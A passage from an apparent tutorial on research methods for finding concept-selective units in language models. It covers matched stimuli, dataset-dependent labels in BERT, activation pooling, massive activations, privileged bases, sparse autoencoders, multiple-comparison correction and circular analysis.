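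Very close matching can also remove activity that the researcher wants to find. Anna holds a false belief in both versions of the story, and the model may represent it in both before it reaches the last sentence. Subtraction would then remove the units that represent her belief and leave those that use it to answer the question. A second control, in which Anna watches Ben move the keys, would help to recover the missing units. But the correct answer then changes from "drawer" to "shelf", so the researcher must also write stories in which the keys move from the shelf to the drawer. The order in which the story mentions the two places must vary too, because otherwise the first place is the right answer whenever Anna misses the move and the second is right whenever she sees it.

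*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) suggests that irrelevant surface differences may affect language models more than people. For some of its stimuli, the study used the same story in both conditions and changed only the question. In one pair, the first question asks what a player in an economic game believes about an offer, and the second asks how much money he will end up with. This controls for topic and most of the vocabulary. The possible answers still differ, since the belief question offers two explanations and the other offers two sums of money. The study recorded activations just before the answer.

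### When the label depends on the dataset

Matching removes differences between conditions, but it cannot correct for what all the stimuli have in common. This limitation matters even more when researchers skip the control condition and label a unit by the inputs that activate it most.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how such labels can mislead. BERT is an early transformer from Google that reads a whole sentence at once rather than generating text from left to right. The researchers fed it 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, two collections from Wikipedia, and novels. They recorded the 768 units of the last layer at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, then listed the ten sentences that activated a given unit most.

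On the Quora questions, the top sentences for unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia collections, they described historical events and opened with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. The model was the same each time, and any one of these lists would have suggested a clear label for the unit.

To find out how common this is, the group had two annotators look for a pattern in each list of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a list contained top sentences or random ones.

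| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random mixture of units | 33 | 82% |
| Randomly chosen sentences | 29 | 14% |

A single unit's patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random mixtures of units produced patterns as well as single units did. But in the image network that Bau and colleagues rotated, mixtures matched far fewer concepts than the original units. Although the two studies used different measures, a readable list of top examples does not show that a unit is special.

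Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the effect to how BERT arranges sentences. If we treat the 768 activations for a sentence as its coordinates, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any axis tend to be neighbours at the edge of their dataset's region, and so to share a theme. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in Norway are mostly Arctic fishing ports, and the ten northernmost in Italy are Alpine villages. Each list has a theme because neighbouring towns resemble one another, not because latitude encodes fishing or mountains.

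Differences in human judgement added to the problem. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 lists, while a second reported 40 patterns in 25 lists. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly at the top of the Quora lists, although the effect persisted when the group removed those sentences.

Some units did have a consistent relation to particular words. The group sorted each dataset into five equal parts by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one part to the next. It did for 23 to 30% of unit-word pairs in any single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce far fewer than 1.9% across four separate datasets, but over nine in ten of the relations found in one dataset did not hold in all the others.

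A label drawn from top-activating examples is a hypothesis about one dataset. The ten strongest Quora questions out of 164,246 show little about what the unit does across the rest of its range. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. They studied the last layer of BERT, a model now long out of date, and looked only informally at earlier layers, but only the particular arrangement of sentences in their explanation is specific to BERT.

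### Pairs that differ in one point of grammar

Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can be closely matched, because changing one word can make a correct sentence incorrect. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) uses sentence pairs from the BLiMP collection, which has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The group ran seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights, recorded every layer's output at the last token, and kept the 1% of units whose activations differed most in size between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

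They checked whether the selection was stable by choosing units separately from each half of the pairs. Depending on the phenomenon, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with about 1% for two random sets. They also took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and repeated the selection. The overlap was again about 1%, so the method does not simply return the units with the largest or most variable activations.

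The group then compared units across phenomena, including several kinds of agreement, in which one word has to match another. In English, a verb agrees with its subject ("the dogs bark"), a determiner with its noun ("these dogs"), and a pronoun such as "herself" with the person it refers to. Units for one kind of agreement overlapped with those for another by 15 to 23% on average, compared with 6 to 8% for phenomena that do not involve agreement. Most other categories in BLiMP showed no such overlap, and no unit in any model was selected for all 67 phenomena. In Gemma, the only model the group tested on other languages, units for English agreement overlapped with those for Russian by 10% and Chinese by 2%.

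An ungrammatical sentence is also unexpected, so the shared units might respond to any word that does not fit. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested this by replacing a noun or verb in correct sentences with another of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the sentences stayed grammatical. Units selected with these pairs overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. They conclude that the agreement units respond mainly to grammar. But 13.3% is only slightly below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement, and well above the overlap between agreement and the other grammatical phenomena. The units for different kinds of agreement may therefore overlap partly because they respond to odd words.

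The choice of 1% is arbitrary, so the group repeated the analysis with 0.5% and 5% of units. Agreement stood out as a category at all three percentages. They also set the selected units to zero and measured the fall in accuracy on pairs they had not used for selection.

| Share of units set to zero | Fall in accuracy, selected units | Fall in accuracy, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3 points | 1.0 point |
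| 1% | 7.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 5% | 15.2 points | 12.7 points |

Removing 5% of units at random does nearly as much damage as removing the selected 5%. The evidence that the models depend on these particular units therefore comes from the smaller sets, and it varies a great deal between models. Removing the selected 1% lowered accuracy by 20.9 points in Gemma and by 0.8 in DeepSeek. The gap between selected and random units also narrowed when the group replaced activations with an average value instead of zero. Accuracy then fell by 7.9 points for selected units and 5.8 for random ones.

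A program generated the BLiMP sentences from templates, so the two halves of a phenomenon's sentences resemble each other more than two samples of ordinary English would. Following the logic of the BERT study, the group repeated the selection on three other collections of sentence pairs. The units selected from these collections overlapped with those from BLiMP significantly more than expected by chance, even though the collections differ in sentence length and in how the sentences were written.

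### How many stimuli are enough

One of those other collections had only 40 usable pairs. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split it into halves of 20, the units from the two halves overlapped less with each other than the units from the whole collection overlapped with those from BLiMP. The researchers attributed this to the small number of pairs.

Brain studies can use fewer stimuli, such as the ten belief stories and ten record stories that AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed. A voxel combines the signals of many cells, so the accidental preferences of single cells for a name or a setting largely cancel out. Neuroscientists can also check whether the same region responds across participants. A study that ranks the individual units of one network has neither safeguard against accidental differences between the stories.

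With only ten stimuli per condition, a study will select many irrelevant units and miss most of the relevant ones. Suppose that no unit truly distinguishes the two conditions and that activations across stimuli roughly follow a bell curve. With ten stimuli per condition, the top 1% of units will still differ by about 1.1 standard deviations or more by chance. With 100 per condition, that cut-off falls to about 0.33. A unit with a large real difference of 0.8 standard deviations would pass the first cut-off only about one time in four, but would pass the second almost every time.

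Tsvilodub and colleagues used 100 stimuli per condition and found evidence for theory-of-mind units that the smaller set had not provided, although they also used different stories and recorded activations at a different token.

The number of stimuli a study needs depends on how large the real differences are and how much the stimuli vary. Matched pairs reduce this number if the statistical test compares each target with its own control, because whatever the two share then cancels out. Tsvilodub and colleagues used such a test for their paired stories, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues treated the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as two unrelated groups. Researchers can check whether they have enough stimuli by selecting units from each half of the set and adding new stimuli until the overlap between the two selections stops rising. The new stimuli need to differ in substance, since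 a hundred copies of Anna's story with new names and furniture would produce a high overlap but still test only one story. A larger sample also doesn't remove a confound, which will appear in both halves and inflate the overlap.

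## Choosing what to record: units, positions and directions

After preparing the stimuli, a researcher has to choose which activations to compare. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 outputs each, so a twelve-token sentence produces about 1.6 million layer outputs, and the blocks inside the layers compute many more numbers. Two researchers with the same model and stimuli can select different units because they reduced these numbers differently.

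### Which part of a layer

The localizer studies described so far mostly record the output of each layer, which is the residual stream at that point. A difference that layer 5 adds to one coordinate of the stream usually remains there in later layers, so a ranking of all layer outputs in a 32-layer model can include it more than twenty times without showing where it arose.

A researcher can instead record what each block adds to the stream. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their search this way, they found the units for agreement mostly in the output of the feed-forward blocks. Units for several other phenomena, such as the rules for where "any" and "ever" can appear, were mostly in the output of the attention blocks. They suggest that feed-forward blocks handle short-range relations and attention blocks handle long-range ones. But a feed-forward block processes each token position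 separately, so it can detect that a verb does not match its subject only after an attention block has brought in information about the subject. The block with the most responsive units may therefore perform only part of the computation.

Another option is to record the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, as Han and colleagues did. The neurons they identified for language and for three kinds of reasoning were mainly in the middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in the early layers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the block outputs and found few grammar units in the middle layers. The two studies also used different models, tasks and scores, so where they recorded may not explain the disagreement.

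### Which token

Most analyses need one number per unit for each stimulus, but the network produces one for every token. Researchers either use the value at the last token or pool the values from all the tokens. Mean pooling takes the average, and max pooling takes the highest value. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 at two tokens of a 40-token text and 0 elsewhere. The mean is 0.5, the maximum is 10, and the last-token value is 0 unless the last token is one of the two.

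No single token position or pooling method is best in general. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in sentences, and max pooling for social and governance content. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), mean pooling worked better than the last token for finding a direction for each language, partly because the last token is often a punctuation mark. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that mean and max pooling gave similar results, while the last token was unstable and varied between models. The best choice can also change between languages within one model. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), one model's concept directions in English had a reliability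 of 0.85 at the last token and 0.72 with mean pooling, while those in Yoruba had 0.10 and 0.33.

Pooling can also change a study's conclusion. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) looked for traces of a concept the model had been told to avoid. At the last token, the trace was brief and limited to early layers. With mean pooling, it persisted through almost the whole network. These results are compatible. If the instruction names the concept, the average includes the tokens that name it. A trace at those tokens shows that the model still represents the instruction, but it does not show that the concept affects the next word.

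A direction found at one position may not work at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimated directions at the last token, then applied them to every token and kept the highest score. This detected the concepts less well than scoring only the last token. Estimating the directions from all tokens might have worked better, but the study did not try this.

There is no standard choice, so a researcher can try several and keep the best. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) chose, for each model, the combination of layer and pooling method that best predicted brain activity. A model with 32 layers and two pooling methods gives 64 combinations. The best of them will look good partly by luck unless the researcher tests it on new data.

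### Sign and scale

An activation in the residual stream can be negative, and a strongly negative value can affect later layers as much as a strongly positive one. Researchers can compare either the signed values or their magnitudes. The table gives invented average activations for three units, assuming little variation within each condition.

| | Target | Control | Difference in value | Difference in magnitude |
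|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unit B | −6 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Unit C | 3 | −3 | 6 | 0 |

A contrast of values ranks unit C highest and unit B lowest. A contrast of magnitudes selects A and B but misses C, although C separates the conditions best. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared magnitudes, so they could not have found units like C.

The choice also affects what counts as an unresponsive unit. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, compared signed values averaged over all tokens. As a control group, they used the units with the lowest t-values, which they described as the least involved in the task. But the lowest t-values are large negative ones, so in the arithmetic contrast these units have higher activations for easy sums than for hard ones. Ablating them lowered accuracy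 on mathematics questions more than ablating the highest-ranked units. The group found this unexpected, but it is less surprising if both sets respond to arithmetic. Units with t-values near zero would have been a better control. This problem does not affect their comparison with random units, in which ablating the highest-ranked units also did not do significantly more harm.

Raw differences between conditions are hard to compare across units because some units vary far more than others. Suppose one unit differs by 5 between conditions but typically varies by 50 from one stimulus to the next, while another differs by 0.5 and varies by 0.5. The first unit has the larger raw difference, but the second has the larger standardized difference, which is the raw difference divided by the variation (1 against 0.1). The standardized difference is the better guide to which unit distinguishes the conditions.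 It is a weaker guide to the effect on the model, since a small but consistent difference may be too weak for later layers to use.

### A few enormous activations

In many language models, a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, counted an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeded 100 and was at least about 1,000 times the median. In one set of about 40,000 activations from LLaMA-2-7B, the four largest had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. The model's massive activations always occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break.

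These activations carry almost no information about the text. When the group set the four to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual values instead did not change accuracy, so the model needs them only as constants. The group also found that the activations draw attention in later layers to the tokens where they occur.

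Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks add the extreme values, called massive activations, to the residual stream and a few late blocks subtract them, so they affect recordings from most of the layers in between. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them to a single coordinate in the input of one early feed-forward block. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, that coordinate had a value of 8.8 at the first token of a meaningless five-token string, while every other coordinate at that token was below 2 in magnitude. When the researchers gave the block random numbers, its output contained massive activations if the largest number was in that coordinate, but not if it was in either of two others they tried.

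Massive activations can turn a trivial difference between stimuli, such as two extra tokens, into a large contrast. The largest activation in LLaMA-2-7B averages 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141. When activations are averaged over tokens, it adds about 256 to its coordinate in a ten-token text and 213 in a twelve-token text. The difference of 43 is more than 200 times the median activation and comes entirely from length. Standardizing does not remove it, because the averaged values have a standard deviation of only 12 to 14 across texts of the same length, so the difference is still more than three standard deviations.

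Last-token recordings have a similar problem with punctuation. If the target sentences end in a full stop and the control strings do not, the last token of a target can be the first full stop in the text, and the contrast will select the coordinates that have massive activations at that token. Ablating those coordinates would then severely impair the model, regardless of what the study was testing.

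A researcher can reduce these risks by matching the conditions for length and punctuation, leaving the first token out of averages, and checking whether any selected coordinate has extreme values. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used random relabelling as a control, but this cannot rule out these risks because it removed every systematic difference between the conditions, including any differences in length or punctuation.

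Some coordinates have extreme values on most inputs, rather than only at a few tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that in the last layer, these coordinates make the model more likely to predict common words. Comparing a condition that tends to lead to common words with one that tends to lead to rare words could therefore select these coordinates.

### When a concept lies between units

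Even with the right token and scale, a single unit may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose the presence of a concept shifts the activations of two units by a total distance of 1, in the direction

$$\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} \approx (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

Each unit then shows only 71% of the difference. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the two new units are mixtures of the old ones:

$$u_1' = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2' = \frac{u_2 - u_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

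The same shift becomes (1, 0), so the whole difference appears in the first new unit and none in the second, although the concept has not changed.

The loss is much greater in a real model. If a concept is spread evenly over 4,096 units, each unit shows only 1/√4,096, or about 1.6%, of the difference between conditions along the concept's direction. Suppose that difference is 4 standard deviations, and that the units vary independently and by the same amount. With 100 stimuli per condition, the expected t-value is about 28 along the concept's direction but only 0.4 for each unit, so a researcher who tested every unit separately would miss the difference.

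### Where the axes are special

Whether this matters depends on whether the network's concepts tend to line up with its units. They might inside a feed-forward block, because the block applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, and rotating the activations first would change the result. This makes the neurons special axes, which researchers call a privileged basis.

The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Each block reads from it by multiplying it by a weight matrix and writes to it through another matrix. Rotating the stream and adjusting all the matrices to match would change the stream's activations but leave the model's outputs the same.

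The rescaling steps between blocks complicate this. Layer normalization, common in older models, subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each one by its own factor. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) points out that neither operation is compatible with an arbitrary rotation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the overall size of the list. *ARO* (2026) notes that this division works the same way in rotated axes, and engineers can absorb the separate factors for each coordinate into the next matrix.

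The design of these models therefore gives no reason to expect meaningful axes in the stream, but extreme values still appear in particular coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why at the AI company Anthropic. They measured how unevenly the values at one token are spread over the coordinates, using the kurtosis:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

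Here $x_i$ is the value of coordinate $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average and $d$ is the number of coordinates. If concepts lay in random directions, the values should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a model with 200 million weights, the kurtosis was far above 3. When the researchers rotated the activations at random, it fell to almost exactly 3.

The researchers then tested possible causes. Replacing layer normalization with a version of RMSNorm did not remove the effect. Rotating the whole modified model after training hardly changed its predictions, so the effect does not depend on how computers round numbers in particular coordinates. They also trained a model in which every block read and wrote through its own fixed random rotation. It performed as well as the original, but its residual stream had a kurtosis close to 3. Because the model can perform well without special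 axes, the researchers suspected that the axes are a side effect of Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam sets a separate step size for each weight, so it depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

Later experiments support this explanation. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a model with 12 million weights developed special axes when trained with Adam but not with ordinary gradient descent. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but whose weights were rotated relative to each other inside the attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block. The two stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the weight products that determine attention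 differed by 56%. Because the rotations were inside the heads, the results confirm that Adam depends on the axes but do not directly explain the residual stream.

A high kurtosis also does not show that ordinary concepts line up with units, because a few extreme coordinates can produce it while everything else lies in arbitrary directions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only the models' own axes and may have missed structure in other directions. A researcher can test whether the original axes matter by rotating the activations at random and repeating the localizer. If the rotated units separate new stimuli just as well, the original units are no better than randomly chosen directions for distinguishing those stimuli.

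### Several concepts in one unit

In the two-unit example, a second concept could lie along (−1, 1)/√2, at right angles to the first. Each unit would then respond to both concepts, even if they are unrelated. Researchers call such units polysemantic. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), polysemantic units are common even among feed-forward neurons, whose axes are special.

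A rotation would separate these two concepts, because there are as many units as concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have units, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. No rotation can then give every feature its own unit. Two units, for example, can hold three features at angles of 120 degrees:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

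Multiplying the activations by a feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives a reading for that feature. If only $f_1$ is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If $f_2$ and $f_3$ are both present, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the reading for each of those two features is 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Most topics are absent from most texts, so a language model could use this arrangement on a large scale. The hypothesis is difficult to test directly because nobody has a complete list of a model's features.

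A polysemantic unit resembles a voxel, since both combine signals that a researcher would like to separate. But a voxel mixes cells because the scanner is too coarse, so a finer instrument could distinguish them. Recording a unit more precisely would not help, because it is already the smallest element of the network. Pattern analysis can help separate the unit's features because it uses many units together, and the other units contain the same features in different proportions.

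### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie in unknown directions, a researcher can try to learn those directions from the activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes this approach as attacking superposition with dictionary learning. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It converts a list of activations $x$ into a longer list of feature values $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$:

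$$f = \max(0,\ W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the learned directions, usually fixed at length 1. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over a large sample of activations. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $x$. The second penalises feature values, so that only a few are above zero for any one token. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two.

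The three features above show why this can find the right directions. Suppose only $f_2$ is present, so the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains only the axes, in both directions, can rebuild these activations exactly, but its feature values add up to 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. A dictionary that contains $f_2$ can also rebuild them exactly, with a single feature value of 1, so its penalty is lower.

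The autoencoder's features are a new set of elements to record, often several times more numerous than the units. A researcher can run the same contrast on them and inspect the texts that activate each one. But the autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so a contrast between features will miss any difference that lies in the error. The researcher chooses the number of features, so it does not show how many the network has. Labels based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for both units and random mixtures of units. Readable features are also weaker evidence of what a network has learned if an autoencoder trained on an untrained network produces them too.

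Readable features are therefore not enough to show that sparse autoencoders improve on simpler methods. A fair test would compare the best feature with the best single unit and with the difference between the average activations in the two conditions. Each would be selected on one set of stimuli and scored on another. The difference in averages is a demanding baseline because it takes almost no computation and recovers the diagonal direction in the two-unit example exactly. But it requires labelled stimuli, so it can find only distinctions that a researcher has already thought to test. An autoencoder trains without labels, so it might reveal a distinction that nobody built into the stimuli.

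## Deciding which differences are real: many comparisons and circular analysis

Almost every unit in a model will have a slightly different average activation in two conditions, and so will the directions or autoencoder features a researcher might record instead. Some of these differences come from the property under study, but others come from the particular sentences in each set and would disappear with new ones. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how large a difference chance alone can produce, and how that size changes when a study compares tens of thousands of units at once.

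### Testing one unit

Welch's t-test compares the averages of two groups without assuming that both groups vary by the same amount:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a unit's average activation in a condition, $s^2$ is the variance of its activations and $n$ is the number of stimuli. Suppose a unit's activations are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 for five sentences, and 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 for five strings of non-words. The averages are 6 and 3, and the variances are 2.5 and 0.5, so

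$$t = \frac{6 - 3}{\sqrt{2.5/5 + 0.5/5}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{0.6}} \approx 3.87$$

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the unit's true averages were equal. It depends on t and on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how well such small samples pin down the variances:

$$\nu = \frac{(0.5 + 0.1)^2}{0.5^2/4 + 0.1^2/4} \approx 5.5$$

With these values, p is about 0.01, so a researcher who had planned to test only this unit could call the difference significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

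### Testing 131,072 units

A researcher who applies the same standard to every layer output of a 32-layer model with 4,096 units per layer should expect

$$131{,}072 \times 0.05 \approx 6{,}554$$

false positives if no unit truly distinguishes the conditions. About 1,311 units would do as well as the one in the example. These are averages. Because many units vary together, one set of stimuli might produce a few hundred false positives and another might produce 20,000.

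The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/131,072, or about 3.8 in 10 million. It limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The correction works even when the tests are correlated, but it is then stricter than necessary. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, and a coordinate of the residual stream has similar values in successive layers, so the 32 tests of that coordinate are not independent.

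Many localizer studies do not need such strong protection. A researcher who wants a list of 1,000 units may be able to tolerate 50 wrong ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the accepted units, below a chosen level such as 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank $k$ out of $m$ with a limit of $0.05 \times k/m$. The researcher then finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit and accepts every unit up to that rank. The table applies the procedure to invented p-values for ten units.

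| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.06 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 | No |

The procedure accepts the first four units, including the third, whose p-value was above its own limit. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would accept five, and the Bonferroni correction only one. The threshold also depends on the data. If 2,000 of 131,072 units pass, the limit for the last of them is about 0.00076, which is 2,000 times the Bonferroni threshold. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of correlated ones.

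### The dead salmon

In June 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented a poster at a brain-mapping conference about scanning a dead salmon, titled *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. While the salmon was in the scanner, they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Twelve blocks of photographs alternated with periods of rest. The group then used ordinary software to compare the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest.

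With a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels, they found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. When they controlled the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate at 5%, or even at 25%, they found no active voxels.

Bennett had first analysed the scan while helping to prepare a talk on multiple comparisons. In a blog post quoted in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, he wrote that he had expected some false positives among 65,000 voxels, but was surprised to find three false positives together along the brain's midline, where a real activation might have been.

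*The Failure of Blobology* (2022) disputes the usual lesson and attributes the result to susceptibility artefacts, which are distortions of the magnetic field near boundaries between materials. Correction for multiple comparisons isn't designed to remove a systematic distortion. The active voxels did disappear after correction, as false positives from random noise should, but a weak artefact could have too.

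Uncorrected analyses like the salmon's were common at the time. Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of fMRI papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 corrected for multiple comparisons, as did 60% in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had done so. Uncorrected analyses often relied instead on a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues object that this combination has no known error rate, since researchers applied the same cut-offs whether they tested 15,000 voxels or 45,000.

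### Why the top 1% is not a test

Localizer studies that keep the top 1% of units always select some units, so the ranking cannot show that no unit responds. The table below shows what the top 1% would look like if every difference were due to chance and activations followed a bell curve. The last column gives the difference a single unit would need to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 131,072 units. Differences are in standard deviations.

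| Stimuli per condition | Lowest t-value in the top 1% | Average difference in the top 1% | Difference needed to pass Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.55 | 1.35 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 240 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

A t-value of 2.55 would be significant in a study of one unit. But when researchers rank 131,072 units, the last unit they select would have this t-value even if the localizer had found nothing. Researchers could therefore report the lowest t-value among their selected units alongside the percentage they kept. With 240 stimuli per condition, the whole selection could be noise if the lowest value is near 2.3, while every selected unit passes the Bonferroni threshold if the lowest value is above about 5.2.

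A fixed percentage can also select too few units. If 10,000 units truly respond to language, the top 1% contains at most 1,310 of them, and a study that ablates only those units may underestimate what the model loses.

Replacing the ranking with a significance test would let very small differences pass, because a researcher can give a model far more stimuli than a person in a scanner could read. With 10,000 stimuli per condition, a difference of only 0.075 standard deviations would pass the Bonferroni threshold, even though the activations in the two conditions would overlap almost completely. Given enough text, a large share of a model's units could pass the threshold for almost any contrast. The test shows that a difference is unlikely to be zero, but the researcher still needs its size to decide whether it matters.

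### Measuring an effect on the data that selected it

Suppose a researcher records units whose activations are only noise, using ten stimuli per condition, selects the top 1% by the difference between two conditions, and plots their responses to the same stimuli. The plot will show an average difference of 1.35 standard deviations, well above the 0.8 conventionally considered large. With new stimuli, the difference would average about zero. Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose what to measure and to measure it.

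*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed that the error can occur even in an apparently careful design. Participants looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels in the lower temporal lobe that differed between any two conditions. They split the data in half only after this selection. They then learned the average pattern for each condition from one half and used these patterns to identify the conditions in the other half. They could identify both the kind of object and the participant's task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

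They then replaced the brain recordings with random numbers, and the accuracy was about the same. They had selected voxels using all the data before splitting it, which favoured voxels that happened to behave alike in both halves. When they repeated the analysis without using the test data for selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, it fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the task. The object result was therefore real but exaggerated, and the task result came entirely from the selection.

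Correcting for multiple comparisons does not prevent this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region with the contrast A − D, properly corrected, and then compared A with B in the same data. In 20 of 100 simulations, they found a difference significant at the 5% level, though none existed. Selecting on A − D favours voxels where noise has raised the response to A, so A seems to produce a stronger response than B.

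The same bias would affect a study that selected language units by contrasting sentences with non-words, then used the same sentences to show that the units prefer sentences to lists of real words. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided it by using new stimuli to record the units' responses in the four conditions.

Circular analysis was common in brain imaging. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim. Vul and colleagues criticised a similar practice in social neuroscience, where researchers picked voxels that correlated strongly with a trait such as personality and then reported the strength of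 that correlation. Critics called the results "voodoo correlations".

### Splitting the stimuli

The remedy is to select units with one set of stimuli and measure them with another. Suppose a researcher divides the stimuli in half and finds these differences between conditions for five units (invented figures, in standard deviations):

| Unit | First half | Second half | All stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
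| 1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.45 |

If the researcher selects the two highest units on all the stimuli and averages them on the same stimuli, the result is 0.88. To avoid circularity, the researcher can select the units on one half of the stimuli and measure them on the other. Units 1 and 2 are highest on the first half and average 0.5 on the second. Units 2 and 4 are highest on the second half and average 0.45 on the first. The mean of the two estimates is about 0.48, little more than half the circular figure.

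This exchange is a simple form of cross-validation. With more parts, the researcher holds out each one in turn and selects units afresh from the rest, so most of the data contributes to every selection. As the example shows, the selected units can differ each time, so the final figure measures how well the method works rather than how well one fixed set of units does.

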